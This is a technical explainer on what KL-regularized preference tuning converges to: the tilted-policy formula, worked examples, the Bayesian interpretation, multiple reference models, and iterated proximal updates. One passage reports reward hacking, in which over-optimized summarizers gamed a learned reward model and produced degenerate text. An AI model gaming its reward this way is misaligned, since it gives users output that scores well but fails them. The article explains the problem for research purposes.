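# What KL-Regularized Preference Tuning Converges To, According to Proximal Optimization Theory

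## What is KL-regularized preference tuning, and what is meant by its target?

KL-regularized preference tuning adjusts a language model so that people prefer its responses. Developers ask human raters which of two responses to a prompt is better, fit a numerical score to the raters' choices, and then train the model to produce higher-scoring responses. During this training, they also apply a penalty for moving away from the model's earlier behavior. The penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

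The KL penalty predates RLHF. It comes from KL control, a branch of optimal control theory in which a controller earns reward but is penalized for departing from a default behavior. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu et al., 2016) brought it to neural sequence models for generating melodies and drug-like molecules. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) then applied it to GPT-2, a pretrained language model, with a reward fitted to human choices.

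The target is the one distribution over responses that the best possible model would have when the penalty is included. It is a compromise that depends on the scores, the earlier model's probabilities and the weight of the penalty. Without the penalty, the best possible model would give only the top-scoring response or responses.

### A language model as a policy

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and each token's probability depends on everything before it. The probability of a complete response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Theorists usually work with complete responses rather than individual tokens. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), for example, treats the model as a policy, a rule π(y|x) that gives a probability to every possible response y to a prompt x. Answering a prompt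 is then treated as a single choice among all possible responses, with one reward for the whole response.

Nobody can find the best policy by listing every possible response, because there are too many. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so there are more than 10^112 possible continuations of 24 tokens, the length Ziegler and colleagues used in training.

Here, "base model" means the model that tuning starts from, even though developers have often already fine-tuned it on examples of good answers.

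### From comparisons to a reward

People are poor at giving responses consistent absolute marks. Ziegler and colleagues found this in early experiments and switched to asking which response was best. To turn such choices into a score, most work relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that each response has a hidden reward r and that only the difference between two rewards matters:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

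When two responses have equal rewards, raters choose each one 50% of the time. With a gap of 1, they choose the higher-reward response about 73% of the time, and with a gap of 3, about 95%. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to output a number for each prompt and response. Training lowers the average of −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)) over the collected pairs, which amounts to logistic regression on reward differences.

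Comparisons do not fully determine the reward. Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that adding any constant to the rewards of all responses to one prompt leaves every preference probability unchanged. This does not affect which policy is best, because the constant changes every policy's average reward on that prompt by the same amount. However, it does mean that a raw score does not show whether a response is good in absolute terms. A more serious limit is that raters see only the responses sampled for them, so the reward model must extrapolate to all others.

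The proxy reward, U, is the score that training optimizes. The true reward, V, is the quality the designers want, which no one can compute directly.

### The objective and its penalty

The policy from which the penalty measures distance is the reference policy, or anchor, π_ref. In the simplest setup it is a frozen copy of the base model. Training then tries to maximize

E[U] − β·KL(π‖π_ref),

where the average E runs over prompts and over responses drawn from π. The KL divergence for one prompt is

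KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y)·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)),

summed over all responses. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat, and it is zero only when the two policies agree. The penalty weight β is therefore a price, in units of reward, for each nat of divergence. Its reciprocal λ = 1/β is the tilt, the strength with which rewards reweight the base model. The simple reciprocal relation holds for a single problem with a fixed anchor. Once the anchor moves, the two quantities come apart.

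A case with two responses is small enough to work by hand. Suppose the base model gives response A with probability 0.8 and response B with probability 0.2, and raters prefer B about 73% of the time, so that U(A) = 0 and U(B) = 1. A policy that gives each response half the time has a KL divergence of

0.5·log(0.5/0.8) + 0.5·log(0.5/0.2) = −0.235 + 0.458 ≈ 0.22 nats.

Other policies, at β = 1, compare as follows.

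| Probability of B | Average reward | KL divergence (nats) | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (base model) | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.83 | −0.03 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.61 | −0.61 |

B has the higher reward, but the optimal policy produces it only about 40% of the time. Halving β to 0.5 raises that probability to about 65%. Doubling both rewards would have the same effect, so a value of β means little unless the scale of the reward is known. Ziegler and colleagues fixed that scale by normalizing their reward model to mean 0 and variance 1 on the base model's samples.

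Published values of β also need converting to the notation here. Huang and colleagues write the weight as 1/η. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) multiplies the reward by 1 − β and the divergence by β, which corresponds to a weight of β/(1 − β).

The divergence is asymmetric because its average runs over the responses that π produces. With the order reversed, the half-and-half policy has a divergence of 0.19 nats instead of 0.22, but the difference can be infinite. A policy that always gives B has a divergence of 1.61 nats, which becomes infinite in the reversed order because the base model often gives A and the policy never does. The penalty that developers use is therefore fairly small for dropping responses and much larger for adding them. Deleting a response that the base model gives 10% of the time, and leaving the rest in their old proportions, produces a divergence of 0.11 nats. Raising a one-in-a-million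 response to 10% produces about 1.06.

This order is also practical. The training algorithm already samples responses from π, so it can subtract β·log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) from each response's reward, as Ziegler and colleagues did. The average of this penalty over responses from π is exactly the KL term.

### Target, path and trained model

"What does this training converge to?" can mean several things, and much confusion comes from mixing them.

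The target is the policy that exactly maximizes the stated objective when every distribution over responses is allowed. In the example at β = 1, it is the policy that gives B about 40% of the time. It depends only on U, π_ref and β, not on the learning rate or optimizer. It also has a closed formula, so studying it requires no training.

The path is the sequence of policies that training passes through, and it depends heavily on the algorithm. Huang and colleagues construct a problem in which the base model readily produces the best response, but plain gradient ascent drives that response's probability close to zero while average reward keeps rising. Progress then stalls for an exponentially long time. This happens with exact gradients, and with or without a KL penalty to the base model.

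The trained model is the policy that exists when training stops. It may fall short of the target because training ended early or stalled, or because no setting of the network's weights represents the target. For the second case, Dymetman (2026) restates in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that maximizing the objective over any restricted set of policies is the same as finding the policy π in that set with the smallest KL(π‖target). The target therefore still determines which available policy is optimal, even when the network cannot represent the target itself. But because KL divergence is asymmetric, as described above, that policy can miss much of the target distribution.

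Ziegler and colleagues measured the shortfall in an experiment that used a sentiment classifier in place of human raters, so they knew the reward exactly. They estimated the target's reward by reweighting many samples from the base model. After two million training continuations, the number used in their main experiments, their policies' reward was still significantly below the best attainable at the same KL divergence. Longer training largely closed this gap. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a 124-million-parameter model and from divergences small enough for the sampling estimate to work.

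They also noticed that runs with the same β, and so the same target, sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences when their random seeds differed. For some experiments they therefore adjusted β during training to keep the divergence near a chosen value, such as 10 nats for the sentiment task. This makes runs easier to compare, but each adjustment also changes the target.

### Why developers add the penalty

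Developers use the KL penalty widely, but its justification is unsettled. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) describes the motivation as "not widely understood". Practitioners give several reasons for the penalty, and these do not all support the same choice of β or of anchor.

The most common one is distrust of the proxy. Reward hacking means gaining proxy reward in ways that lower true reward or fail to raise it. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) trained policies to summarize Reddit posts, using the same reward model with different penalty weights, and asked labelers to compare the results with reference summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. Further optimization made them worse while the predicted score kept rising, and eventually the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with human preference. For a post by a 28-year-old who wanted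 to learn gymnastics, the over-optimized summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and ended in a profane plea for help. Posts about a broken fridge and an unfair roommate drew almost the same phrases. The summaries still conveyed the rough gist, which suggests that the policy had found a style that the reward model overrated and applied it to everything.

A penalty should help here because the reward model was trained mostly on responses like the base model's, and its scores are most reliable near them. But it is not guaranteed to work. The gymnastics summary came from a series of runs that all had a KL term, and the policy that produced it had still reached a divergence of 250.

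The penalty also does not address every way in which U can differ from V. The summarizers that Ziegler and colleagues trained copied whole sentences from Reddit posts 71% of the time, and labelers preferred their output to human-written summaries in 96% of comparisons. The researchers suspected that some labelers were checking for copying as a quick test of accuracy. If so, the labels themselves were flawed, and a reward model that predicted them perfectly would have reproduced the flaw.

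Other reasons for the KL penalty would apply even with a perfect reward model, if it scores only part of what the designers want. Ziegler and colleagues asked raters to judge style alone and relied on the KL term to keep the text coherent and on topic, so the penalty was part of the definition of the task. When they removed it, their sentiment model produced strings such as "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a policy that maximizes a safety reward, which tends to avoid answering at all.

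Diversity belongs here as well, and the algebra shows where it comes from. The negative of the KL divergence splits into two parts,

−KL(π‖π_ref) = H(π) + E[log π_ref(y|x)],

where H(π) is the entropy of the policy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability. The second part rewards responses that the anchor finds likely, and the first rewards variety. Jaques and colleagues compared this objective with a version that kept only the second part. There the optimal policy is deterministic and gives one sequence every time, which is of little use for composing melodies.

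Stability is a different kind of reason for the penalty, because it concerns the course of training. A penalty on divergence limits how far the policy drifts from the responses whose rewards it is currently learning from. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), removing the KL term from a standard algorithm made training collapse when rewards were sparse, with error rising over time. However, those runs started from scratch, and the penalty measured distance from the recent policy that had generated the training batch, so they support keeping each update small but are not evidence for staying near a base model. A developer who adds a fixed base-model penalty only to stabilize training also changes the target.

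Some recent recipes for training reasoning models omit the penalty. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and partner universities, argues that the restriction is unnecessary because a model learning to produce long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point anyway. Citing reward hacking, it also replaces the learned reward model with a rule that checks the final answer. This removes much of the distrust of the reward that justified the penalty. The main experiments in *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) also omit the KL term from both the reward and the loss.

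Dymetman observes that when β is zero and the reward only marks answers right or wrong, every policy that is always right is equally optimal, whether it repeats a single correct answer or keeps all the variety of the base model. The objective no longer defines a single target, and which of these policies training approaches depends on the path it takes.

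## What is the optimum when the anchor stays fixed?

When the reference policy never changes, the target has a closed formula. Multiply the reference policy's probability for each response by exp(U/β), then rescale the products so that they sum to 1:

π_β(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(U(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(y)·exp(U(y)/β).

This distribution is the tilted policy. The formula omits the prompt x because each prompt has its own tilted policy and its own Z. Physicists know the same form as the Gibbs or Boltzmann distribution, with β as the temperature. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, lists several fields that arrived at it separately. Control theorists derived it in 2005 and 2007, and researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it later.

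### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses. The base model gives A 70% of the time, B 29.9% and C 0.1%. Their proxy rewards are 0, 1 and 3, so the rarest response has the highest score. The formula gives C the same probability whether it deserves that score or the reward model made a mistake.

With the base model as the anchor and β = 1, the calculation runs as follows.

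| Response | Base probability | U | exp(U) | Product | Target probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.700 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.7000 | 0.457 |
| B | 0.299 | 1 | 2.718 | 0.8128 | 0.530 |
| C | 0.001 | 3 | 20.086 | 0.0201 | 0.013 |
| Sum | 1.000 | | | Z = 1.5329 | 1.000 |

B overtakes A as the most likely response. C's probability rises about 13-fold, far more than B's, but C still makes up only 1.3% of the target. The average reward rises from 0.302 under the base model to 0.5695 under the target. The target's divergence from the base model is 0.1424 nats, so the objective is 0.5695 − 0.1424 = 0.4271.

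### Deriving the formula

Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, derives the formula with a Lagrange multiplier, the standard tool for maximizing something under a constraint. Here the constraint is that the probabilities sum to 1. Write the objective as a sum over responses and add a term μ·(1 − Σ π(y)) for the constraint:

Σ π(y)·U(y) − β·Σ π(y)·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + μ·(1 − Σ π(y)).

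At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each π(y) is zero:

U(y) − β·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − β − μ = 0.

The last two terms are the same for every response, so the sum of the first two must be as well. This sum is the response's reward, adjusted for its change in probability. If it were higher for C than for A, moving a little probability from A to C would raise the objective. In the example, the sum is 0 + 0.427 for A, 1 − 0.573 for B and 3 − 2.573 for C, which all equal 0.427.

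Solving for π(y) gives π_ref(y)·exp(U(y)/β) times a constant. The probabilities sum to 1, so the constant is 1/Z. The objective is strictly concave (it curves downward in every direction), so Fan concludes that there is no other maximum.

### What Z measures

Z is the average of exp(U/β) over the base model's responses. It makes the probabilities sum to 1, but it also has a useful meaning of its own. Moving Z inside the exponential gives

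π_β(y) = π_ref(y)·exp((U(y) − β·log Z)/β),

so β·log Z is a break-even reward. Responses that score above it gain probability and the others lose it. In the example it is 0.427, the same number as before, so A loses and B and C gain.

For a real prompt, Z has too many terms to compute exactly. It can be estimated by sampling from the base model, but the samples can miss rare responses with high rewards. In the example, 100 samples contain no C about 90% of the time. Missing C has little effect on the estimate at β = 1, where C contributes only 1.3% of Z, but with a small enough β, C would contribute most of Z.

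The formula also requires Z to be finite. Dymetman notes that Z is always finite when the set of responses is finite or the reward has an upper limit. A cap on response length is enough to make the set finite. If neither condition holds, the problem may have no solution. Suppose a base model has one response of each length n, with probability 2^(−n), and the reward equals the length. At β = 1, a policy that always gives the response of length n gets a reward of n and a KL penalty of n·log 2, or about 0.69n. Its objective is about 0.31n, which grows without limit as n increases, so there is no best policy.

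### Training as distribution matching

A second derivation needs no calculus, and it also gives the value of every policy that falls short of the best one. First, write U(y) as β·log exp(U(y)/β) and combine the logarithms in the objective:

E[U] − β·KL(π‖π_ref) = −β·Σ π(y)·log( π(y) / (π_ref(y)·exp(U(y)/β)) ).

By the definition of the tilted policy, the denominator π_ref(y)·exp(U(y)/β) equals Z·π_β(y). Taking Z out of the logarithm leaves

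E[U] − β·KL(π‖π_ref) = β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π_β).

The first term on the right does not depend on π. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when π = π_β. The tilted policy is therefore the unique optimum, and the maximum value is β·log Z. Dymetman stresses that this argument uses no other fact about KL divergence. *DreOPD* (2026) applies the same argument to flow-matching models, which generate continuous data such as images, with integrals in place of sums.

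The divergence on the left of the identity is the one used in the penalty and measures how far the policy is from the anchor, while the one on the right measures how far the policy is from the target. The table shows both for several policies in the example.

| Policy | Average reward | KL(π‖π_ref) | Objective | KL(π‖π_β) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.302 | 0 | 0.302 | 0.125 |
| A and B half the time each | 0.500 | 0.089 | 0.411 | 0.016 |
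| Tilted policy | 0.570 | 0.142 | 0.427 | 0 |
| Always B | 1.000 | 1.207 | −0.207 | 0.634 |
| Always C | 3.000 | 6.908 | −3.908 | 4.335 |

Because β is 1, the last two columns add up to 0.427 in every row. The policy in the second row never gives C, the response with the highest reward, yet its objective is only 0.016 below the optimum. A training run could therefore lose C altogether while its objective barely dropped.

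β·log Z is constant, so the identity proves the earlier claim that maximizing the objective means minimizing KL(π‖π_β), and training doesn't require knowing Z. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) describes each exact gradient step on the objective as a step toward the tilted policy, and concludes that when tuned models lose diversity, the target itself is often the cause. Fan points out, however, that many practical algorithms optimize surrogates that only approximate this objective.

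### Comparing two responses

Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another cancels Z. In logarithms, this gives

log(π_β(y₁)/π_β(y₂)) = log(π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)) + (U(y₁) − U(y₂))/β.

The log-odds under the target are the log-odds under the base model plus the difference in reward divided by β. For C against B, the base log-odds are log(0.001/0.299) = −5.70. At β = 1, the reward difference adds 2, which raises the log-odds to −3.70 and the odds from 1 in 299 to about 1 in 40. To become as likely as B at this β, C would need a reward of about 6.7. More generally, a response ten times rarer than another in the base model needs an extra reward of β·log 10, or about 2.3β, to become equally likely.

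If the reward comes from the Bradley–Terry model and has not been rescaled, exp(U(y₁) − U(y₂)) is the odds that a rater prefers y₁ to y₂. At β = 1, the target's odds are therefore the base model's odds multiplied by the raters' odds. Raters prefer B to A by 2.72 to 1, and the base model's odds of B over A are 0.43 to 1, so the target's odds are 1.16 to 1 in favor of B.

If two responses have the same reward, the second term vanishes and their ratio is the same as in the base model for any β. Suppose B is two wordings of one answer, with base probabilities of 0.200 and 0.099. At β = 1, their target probabilities are 0.355 and 0.176, which is still a ratio of about two to one. GX-Chen and colleagues observe that equal rewards are common when the reward only marks answers right or wrong. Weakening the penalty then makes correct answers more likely as a group, but doesn't make a rare correct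 solution more likely relative to a common one.

A response with zero base probability stays at zero, because multiplying zero by any finite reward factor gives zero. The KL penalty also rules out such a response, since any policy that gives it positive probability has infinite divergence from the base. Language models normally assign every token some positive probability, but very small probabilities tend to stay small. If C had a base probability of one in a million, the target at β = 1 would give it about 13 in a million. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026) similarly conclude in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* that one training method, whose target is a tilt of a frozen reference policy, can keep or reweight the clusters of behavior that the reference already has but cannot add new ones.

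### The Bayesian reading

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as Bayes' rule. The base model is the prior, exp(U/β) is the evidence, and the tilted policy is the posterior, which results from updating the prior on the evidence.

To make this exact, they introduce a yes-or-no event that represents optimality and has probability exp(U) given a response, with β = 1. A probability cannot exceed 1, so their derivation requires rewards of zero or less. Subtracting a large enough constant from every reward meets this requirement without changing the target. In the example, subtracting 3 gives rewards of −3, −2 and 0 and event probabilities of 0.050, 0.135 and 1. Bayes' rule then gives the same 0.457, 0.530 and 0.013 as before.

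These probabilities also let us sample from the tilted policy without training anything. A sampler draws a response from the base model, accepts it with the probability just calculated, and otherwise draws again. The accepted responses follow the tilted policy exactly. In the example, about 7.6% of draws are accepted, so each accepted response takes about 13 draws on average. With realistic rewards and a small β, the number of draws can become enormous.

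Korbak and colleagues regard such filtering and KL-regularized training as two ways to approximate the same posterior. They see the main benefit of the Bayesian view as separating the choice of a distribution that describes the desired behavior from the problem of getting a model to produce it. Either can cause a bad result, and the remedies differ. There are also ways to choose the distribution other than exponentiating a reward. For instance, to stop a dialogue system from cursing, a developer can give weight 0 to every text that contains a curse word and weight 1 to all others, so that the remaining texts keep their relative probabilities under the base model.

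They go further and argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. They say that maximizing reward without a KL term makes models degenerate, while methods that match a target distribution without being equivalent to reinforcement learning get comparable results. This is decent evidence that distribution matching accounts for much of the performance, but it does not show that the base model is the right prior.

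The word "evidence" fits some rewards more literally than others. It fits perfectly in an example from Korbak and colleagues, where U is the log probability that a text is inoffensive. At β = 1, the tilted policy is then the base model conditioned on being inoffensive. At β = 0.5, the formula squares that probability, as if two independent judges had both approved the text. A score fitted to human comparisons has no such natural scale, and Fan uses the more cautious terms "generalized Bayes update" and "pseudo-likelihood". The Bayesian reading therefore explains the form of the target better than it justifies any particular β, and Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that it offers limited guidance on choosing such settings.

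### Models that act in an environment

The Bayesian reading suits a model that writes a single response better than one that acts over many steps. Varied responses may be desirable in writing, but an agent usually has one best action in a given situation, and randomly choosing worse ones has no value in itself. On this view, developers who want variety should include it in the reward, and staying close to the base model is a stopgap until the reward captures what they want.

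Multiple steps are not a mathematical problem in themselves, since a language model already writes one token at a time. Suppose that A begins with "No", and that B and C begin with "Yes". The base model starts with "Yes" 30% of the time, and the average of exp(U) over the responses that begin this way is 2.776. The target's probability of "Yes" is therefore 0.3 × 2.776/1.533 = 0.543, which is the sum of its probabilities for B and C. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives the general rule that the optimal policy tilts each action's probability by the action's long-run value, and that the value of a situation is β·log Z for that situation.

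The difficulty comes from chance events outside the model. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that an agent's actions often have unknown or random effects on its environment, some of which may be irreversible. Suppose that an agent can take a safe action with reward 1 or a gamble that gives reward 3 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise. Its reference policy picks each half the time, and β = 1. The gamble's average reward is 0.9, so the optimal policy picks it slightly less often than the safe action, about 47.5% of the time. Applying Bayes' rule to whole sequences of events gives a different answer. It weights each action by its average exp(reward), which is 0.3·e³ + 0.7 ≈ 6.73 for the gamble and 2.72 for the safe action, so it picks the gamble 71% of the time. The posterior also raises the gamble's chance of success from 30% to about 90%, which no policy can do.

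*Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (Xiong, Shi and colleagues, 2024) avoids this mistake. Its agents solve math problems with a code interpreter, whose output is determined by the environment, and its objective applies the KL penalty only to the agent's own actions. If the same code always gives the same output, the two calculations agree anyway.

Defenders of the Bayesian reading can reply that an agent's policy is a collection of distributions, one for each situation. This view is mathematically sound as long as each action's tilt uses its average value over chance events, as in the 47.5% calculation. Without the penalty, each distribution may collapse onto a single best action, and for an agent that may be the right result. The remaining disagreement is about purpose. Someone who wants a decision-maker can treat closeness to the base model as a temporary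 training aid, but anyone who wants a model of human knowledge and reasoning, or who doubts that a reward model will ever be reliable enough to trust on its own, has a lasting reason to stay close.

### Several anchors

A developer may have more than one model worth staying close to. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) gives the exact optimum for the objective

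E[U] − β·Σ αᵢ·KL(π‖πᵢ),

where the πᵢ are the reference policies and the weights αᵢ are positive and sum to 1. Because KL divergence averages logarithms, the weighted penalties combine into a single penalty that measures distance from the anchors' weighted geometric mean, plus a constant. The target is therefore

π(y) ∝ π₁(y)^α₁ · π₂(y)^α₂ · … · exp(U(y)/β),

and everything derived above for one anchor carries over.

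Suppose we add a second anchor to the example, with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 for A, B and C, and give each anchor weight 0.5. The geometric mean of C's two probabilities is √(0.001 × 0.1) = 0.01. At β = 1, the target becomes about 0.341 for A, 0.543 for B and 0.116 for C. Tilting the ordinary average of the two anchors would give C about 40%. An earlier approximation by Le and colleagues (2024) tilts a weighted harmonic mean, which is even more sensitive to the smaller probability, and would give C less than 3%.

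Because the target is based on a geometric mean of the anchors, it assigns C zero probability if either anchor does, however likely C is under the other and however high its reward. The paper recommends multiple anchors partly to increase diversity, but with this penalty the target can contain only responses that all the anchors already produce.

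## What do repeated updates converge to when the anchor moves?

Many developers move the anchor by training for a while, making the latest policy the new reference policy, and then continuing to train. Huang and colleagues list the DeepSeek, ProRL and Kimi training procedures as examples. As a reason for moving the anchor, they cite the ProRL team's report that the penalty for distance from a fixed reference can come to dominate the loss and slow the policy's progress.

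If the reward stays the same and the anchor is reset to the latest policy after every round, the policy converges to giving only the highest-reward responses, rather than to a compromise between reward and the base model. β determines how many rounds this takes. Developers can preserve the compromise by keeping a penalty for moving away from the base model and adding a separate penalty for moving away from the latest policy. Both results come from optimization methods that predate language models by decades.

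### The proximal point method and mirror descent

Moreau, Martinet and Rockafellar developed the proximal point method between 1965 and 1976. It replaces one hard minimization with a series of easier ones. Ahn (2020), in *From proximal point method to Nesterov's acceleration*, writes each step as

xₜ₊₁ = the x that minimizes f(x) + (1/2η)·‖x − xₜ‖².

The second term penalizes distance from the last point xₜ, and a larger step size η weakens this penalty. The penalty and its slope are both zero at xₜ, so it cannot keep the method there if f still slopes downward. For a convex function, the method therefore stops only at a minimum of f itself, though the penalty affects the path to that minimum.

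Squared distance is a poor measure for probabilities, and a Bregman divergence generalizes it. For any smooth convex function ψ,

D(p, q) = ψ(p) − ψ(q) − ⟨∇ψ(q), p − q⟩,

where the angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding up. This is the height of ψ at p above the tangent drawn at q. It is never negative, because a convex function lies above its tangents. When ψ is half the squared length, D is half the squared distance. When ψ is the negative entropy Σ p·log p, the gradient at q is log q + 1, and the definition becomes

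D(p, q) = Σ p·log(p/q) − Σ p + Σ q.

Probabilities sum to 1, so the last two sums cancel and leave KL(p‖q). A KL penalty toward the latest policy is therefore a proximal term.

Mirror descent, which Nemirovski and Yudin introduced in 1983, uses the same kind of penalty but replaces f with its tangent at the last point. With squared distance, this is ordinary gradient descent. The tangent makes each step easy to compute, but it ignores the curvature of f, so large steps can overshoot. In one of Ahn's examples, the function is 0.1x² + y² and the starting point is (10, 10). With η = 2, the proximal point method moves the y coordinate from 10 to 2. Gradient descent moves it from 10 to −30, and every further step triples the error.

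For a fixed reward the difference disappears. Average reward is Σ π(y)·U(y), which is linear in the probabilities, and the tangent to a linear function is the function itself. Turned around for maximization, both methods give the same update:

πₜ₊₁ = the π that maximizes E[U] − β·KL(π‖πₜ).

Average reward is linear in the probabilities, so an update to them cannot overshoot, however small β is. This does not hold for updates to a network's weights, because average reward is far from linear in those.

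### Full resets

Each round is now the fixed-anchor problem with πₜ in place of the base model, and its solution is the tilted policy πₜ₊₁ ∝ πₜ·exp(U/β), where ∝ means "proportional to". Starting from the base model π_base, the first round multiplies each probability by exp(U/β), the next multiplies by the same factor again, and so on. After t rounds,

πₜ(y) ∝ π_base(y)·exp(t·U(y)/β).

After t rounds, the tilt λ is t/β instead of 1/β. If β changes between rounds, λ is the sum of the 1/β values used so far.

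In the running example, where A, B and C have rewards of 0, 1 and 3, the policy changes as follows with β = 1 and a reset after every round.

| Rounds | A | B | C | Average reward | KL from previous policy | KL from base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.700 | 0.299 | 0.001 | 0.302 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.457 | 0.530 | 0.013 | 0.570 | 0.142 | 0.142 |
| 2 | 0.211 | 0.667 | 0.122 | 1.032 | 0.262 | 0.867 |
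| 3 | 0.047 | 0.406 | 0.547 | 2.047 | 0.550 | 3.446 |
| 4 | 0.004 | 0.091 | 0.905 | 2.807 | 0.310 | 6.035 |
| 5 | 0.000 | 0.013 | 0.986 | 2.973 | 0.058 | 6.757 |

Three rounds at β = 1 give exactly the policy that is optimal for a single fixed-anchor run at β = 1/3. In general, t rounds at β are equivalent to one run at β/t. More rounds therefore weaken the effective penalty, even though the number of rounds doesn't appear in the objective. Ten rounds at β = 0.1 produce a tilt of 100, the same as a single run at β = 0.01.

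After two rounds the policy seems to be settling on B, but two rounds later it gives C nine times out of ten. If the reward model scored C wrongly, stopping after two rounds avoids most of the damage.

Anyone who monitors only the penalty that training applies could underestimate how far the policy has moved from the base model. In the table, no round moves the policy by more than 0.55 nats, and the five moves add up to about 1.3 nats, but the policy ends 6.8 nats from the base model. This is possible because KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality, so a series of small moves can end much further away than their total.

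Dividing every factor exp(t·U(y)/β) by the largest one leaves the normalized probabilities unchanged and gives the highest-reward responses a factor of 1. A response whose reward is lower by Δ has a factor of exp(−t·Δ/β), which shrinks toward zero as t grows. The limit is therefore the base model conditioned on giving one of its highest-reward responses, and it does not depend on β.

When several responses tie for the highest reward, the base model determines their relative probabilities, because tied responses keep their base-model ratio in every round and in the limit. Exact resets therefore converge to the policy with the smallest KL divergence from the base model among those that maximize expected reward. If the reward only marks answers right or wrong, this policy is the base model conditioned on being right.

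### How quickly the reward gap closes

A short proof gives a limit on how much reward the policy can still be missing after t rounds. Let π* be any policy that gives only top-scoring responses. The policy πₜ is the fixed-anchor optimum for a penalty weight of β/t, so on that objective it does at least as well as π*:

E[U under πₜ] − (β/t)·KL(πₜ‖π_base) ≥ E[U under π*] − (β/t)·KL(π*‖π_base).

The divergence on the left is never negative, so removing it cannot break the inequality. Rearranging then gives

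E[U under π*] − E[U under πₜ] ≤ β·KL(π*‖π_base)/t.

The bound is tightest when π* is the base model conditioned on its best responses. The divergence is then log(1/p*), where p* is the base model's total probability of giving a best response. In the example, the divergence is log 1000, or about 6.91.

| Rounds | Actual reward gap | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.43 | 6.91 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 2.30 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 1.38 |

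The actual gap eventually falls much faster than the bound, because each round multiplies the odds of B against C by e⁻², or about 0.14. The bound does not depend on the difference between the best and second-best rewards, so it also holds when they are nearly equal and progress is slow.

Because the bound depends on the logarithm of C's base probability, it would only double if that probability were one in a million instead of one in a thousand. But the bound assumes that each round finds its exact optimum, and a model that learns from its own samples has to produce C before it can learn that C scores well.

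Huang and colleagues state the same result for many prompts. They use the logarithm of the average of 1/p*, their measure of coverage, instead of the average of log(1/p*). This can only make the bound larger, since a few prompts with very rare best responses can dominate the average. They also prove a version for rounds that training solves only approximately, if the errors are small enough.

The bound is a case of a general property of proximal methods. Ahn gives a brief proof of Güler's 1991 result that, for convex functions, the remaining gap is at most a constant divided by the sum of the step sizes. Here the step size is 1/β and the sum is the tilt. Ahn notes that large enough steps can make convergence as fast as one likes, but each step is then about as hard as the original problem. Similarly, preference tuning with a very small β could get close to the final policy in one round, but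 that round would have to cover almost the whole distance.

### Keeping the base model as a second anchor

Developers can have small steps without giving up the base model as an anchor. They keep the penalty of weight β toward the base model throughout and add a proximal charge of weight 1/η toward the latest policy:

πₜ₊₁ = the π that maximizes E[U] − β·KL(π‖π_base) − (1/η)·KL(π‖πₜ).

Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*, call this magnetic mirror descent, with the fixed policy as the magnet. They developed it for two-player zero-sum games, which include problems with a single decision-maker as a special case.

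The solution follows from the rule for several anchors, under which the target is a tilt of the anchors' weighted geometric mean. The total penalty weight is β + 1/η. The base model's share of it is ηβ/(1 + ηβ), and the latest policy's share is 1/(1 + ηβ). Tilting the geometric mean gives

πₜ₊₁ ∝ [πₜ · π_base^(ηβ) · exp(ηU)]^(1/(1 + ηβ)).

This is easier to interpret in logarithms. For the fixed-anchor optimum π_β, log π_β equals log π_base + U/β plus a constant, so the base model and the reward combine into a single term:

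log πₜ₊₁ = (1/(1 + ηβ))·log πₜ + (ηβ/(1 + ηβ))·log π_β + constant.

The new log-probabilities are a weighted average of the current ones and those of π_β, apart from the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Each round therefore multiplies every difference in log-odds between the policy and π_β by 1/(1 + ηβ), so the policy converges to π_β. This limit depends on β but not on η, which affects only how fast the policy converges.

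If the updates start from the base model, the tilt after t rounds is (1/β)·(1 − (1 + ηβ)⁻ᵗ). With β = η = 1, the tilt's distance from its limit of 1 halves each round.

| Rounds | Tilt with full resets | C with full resets | Tilt with both anchors | C with both anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.013 | 0.5 | 0.004 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.122 | 0.75 | 0.007 |
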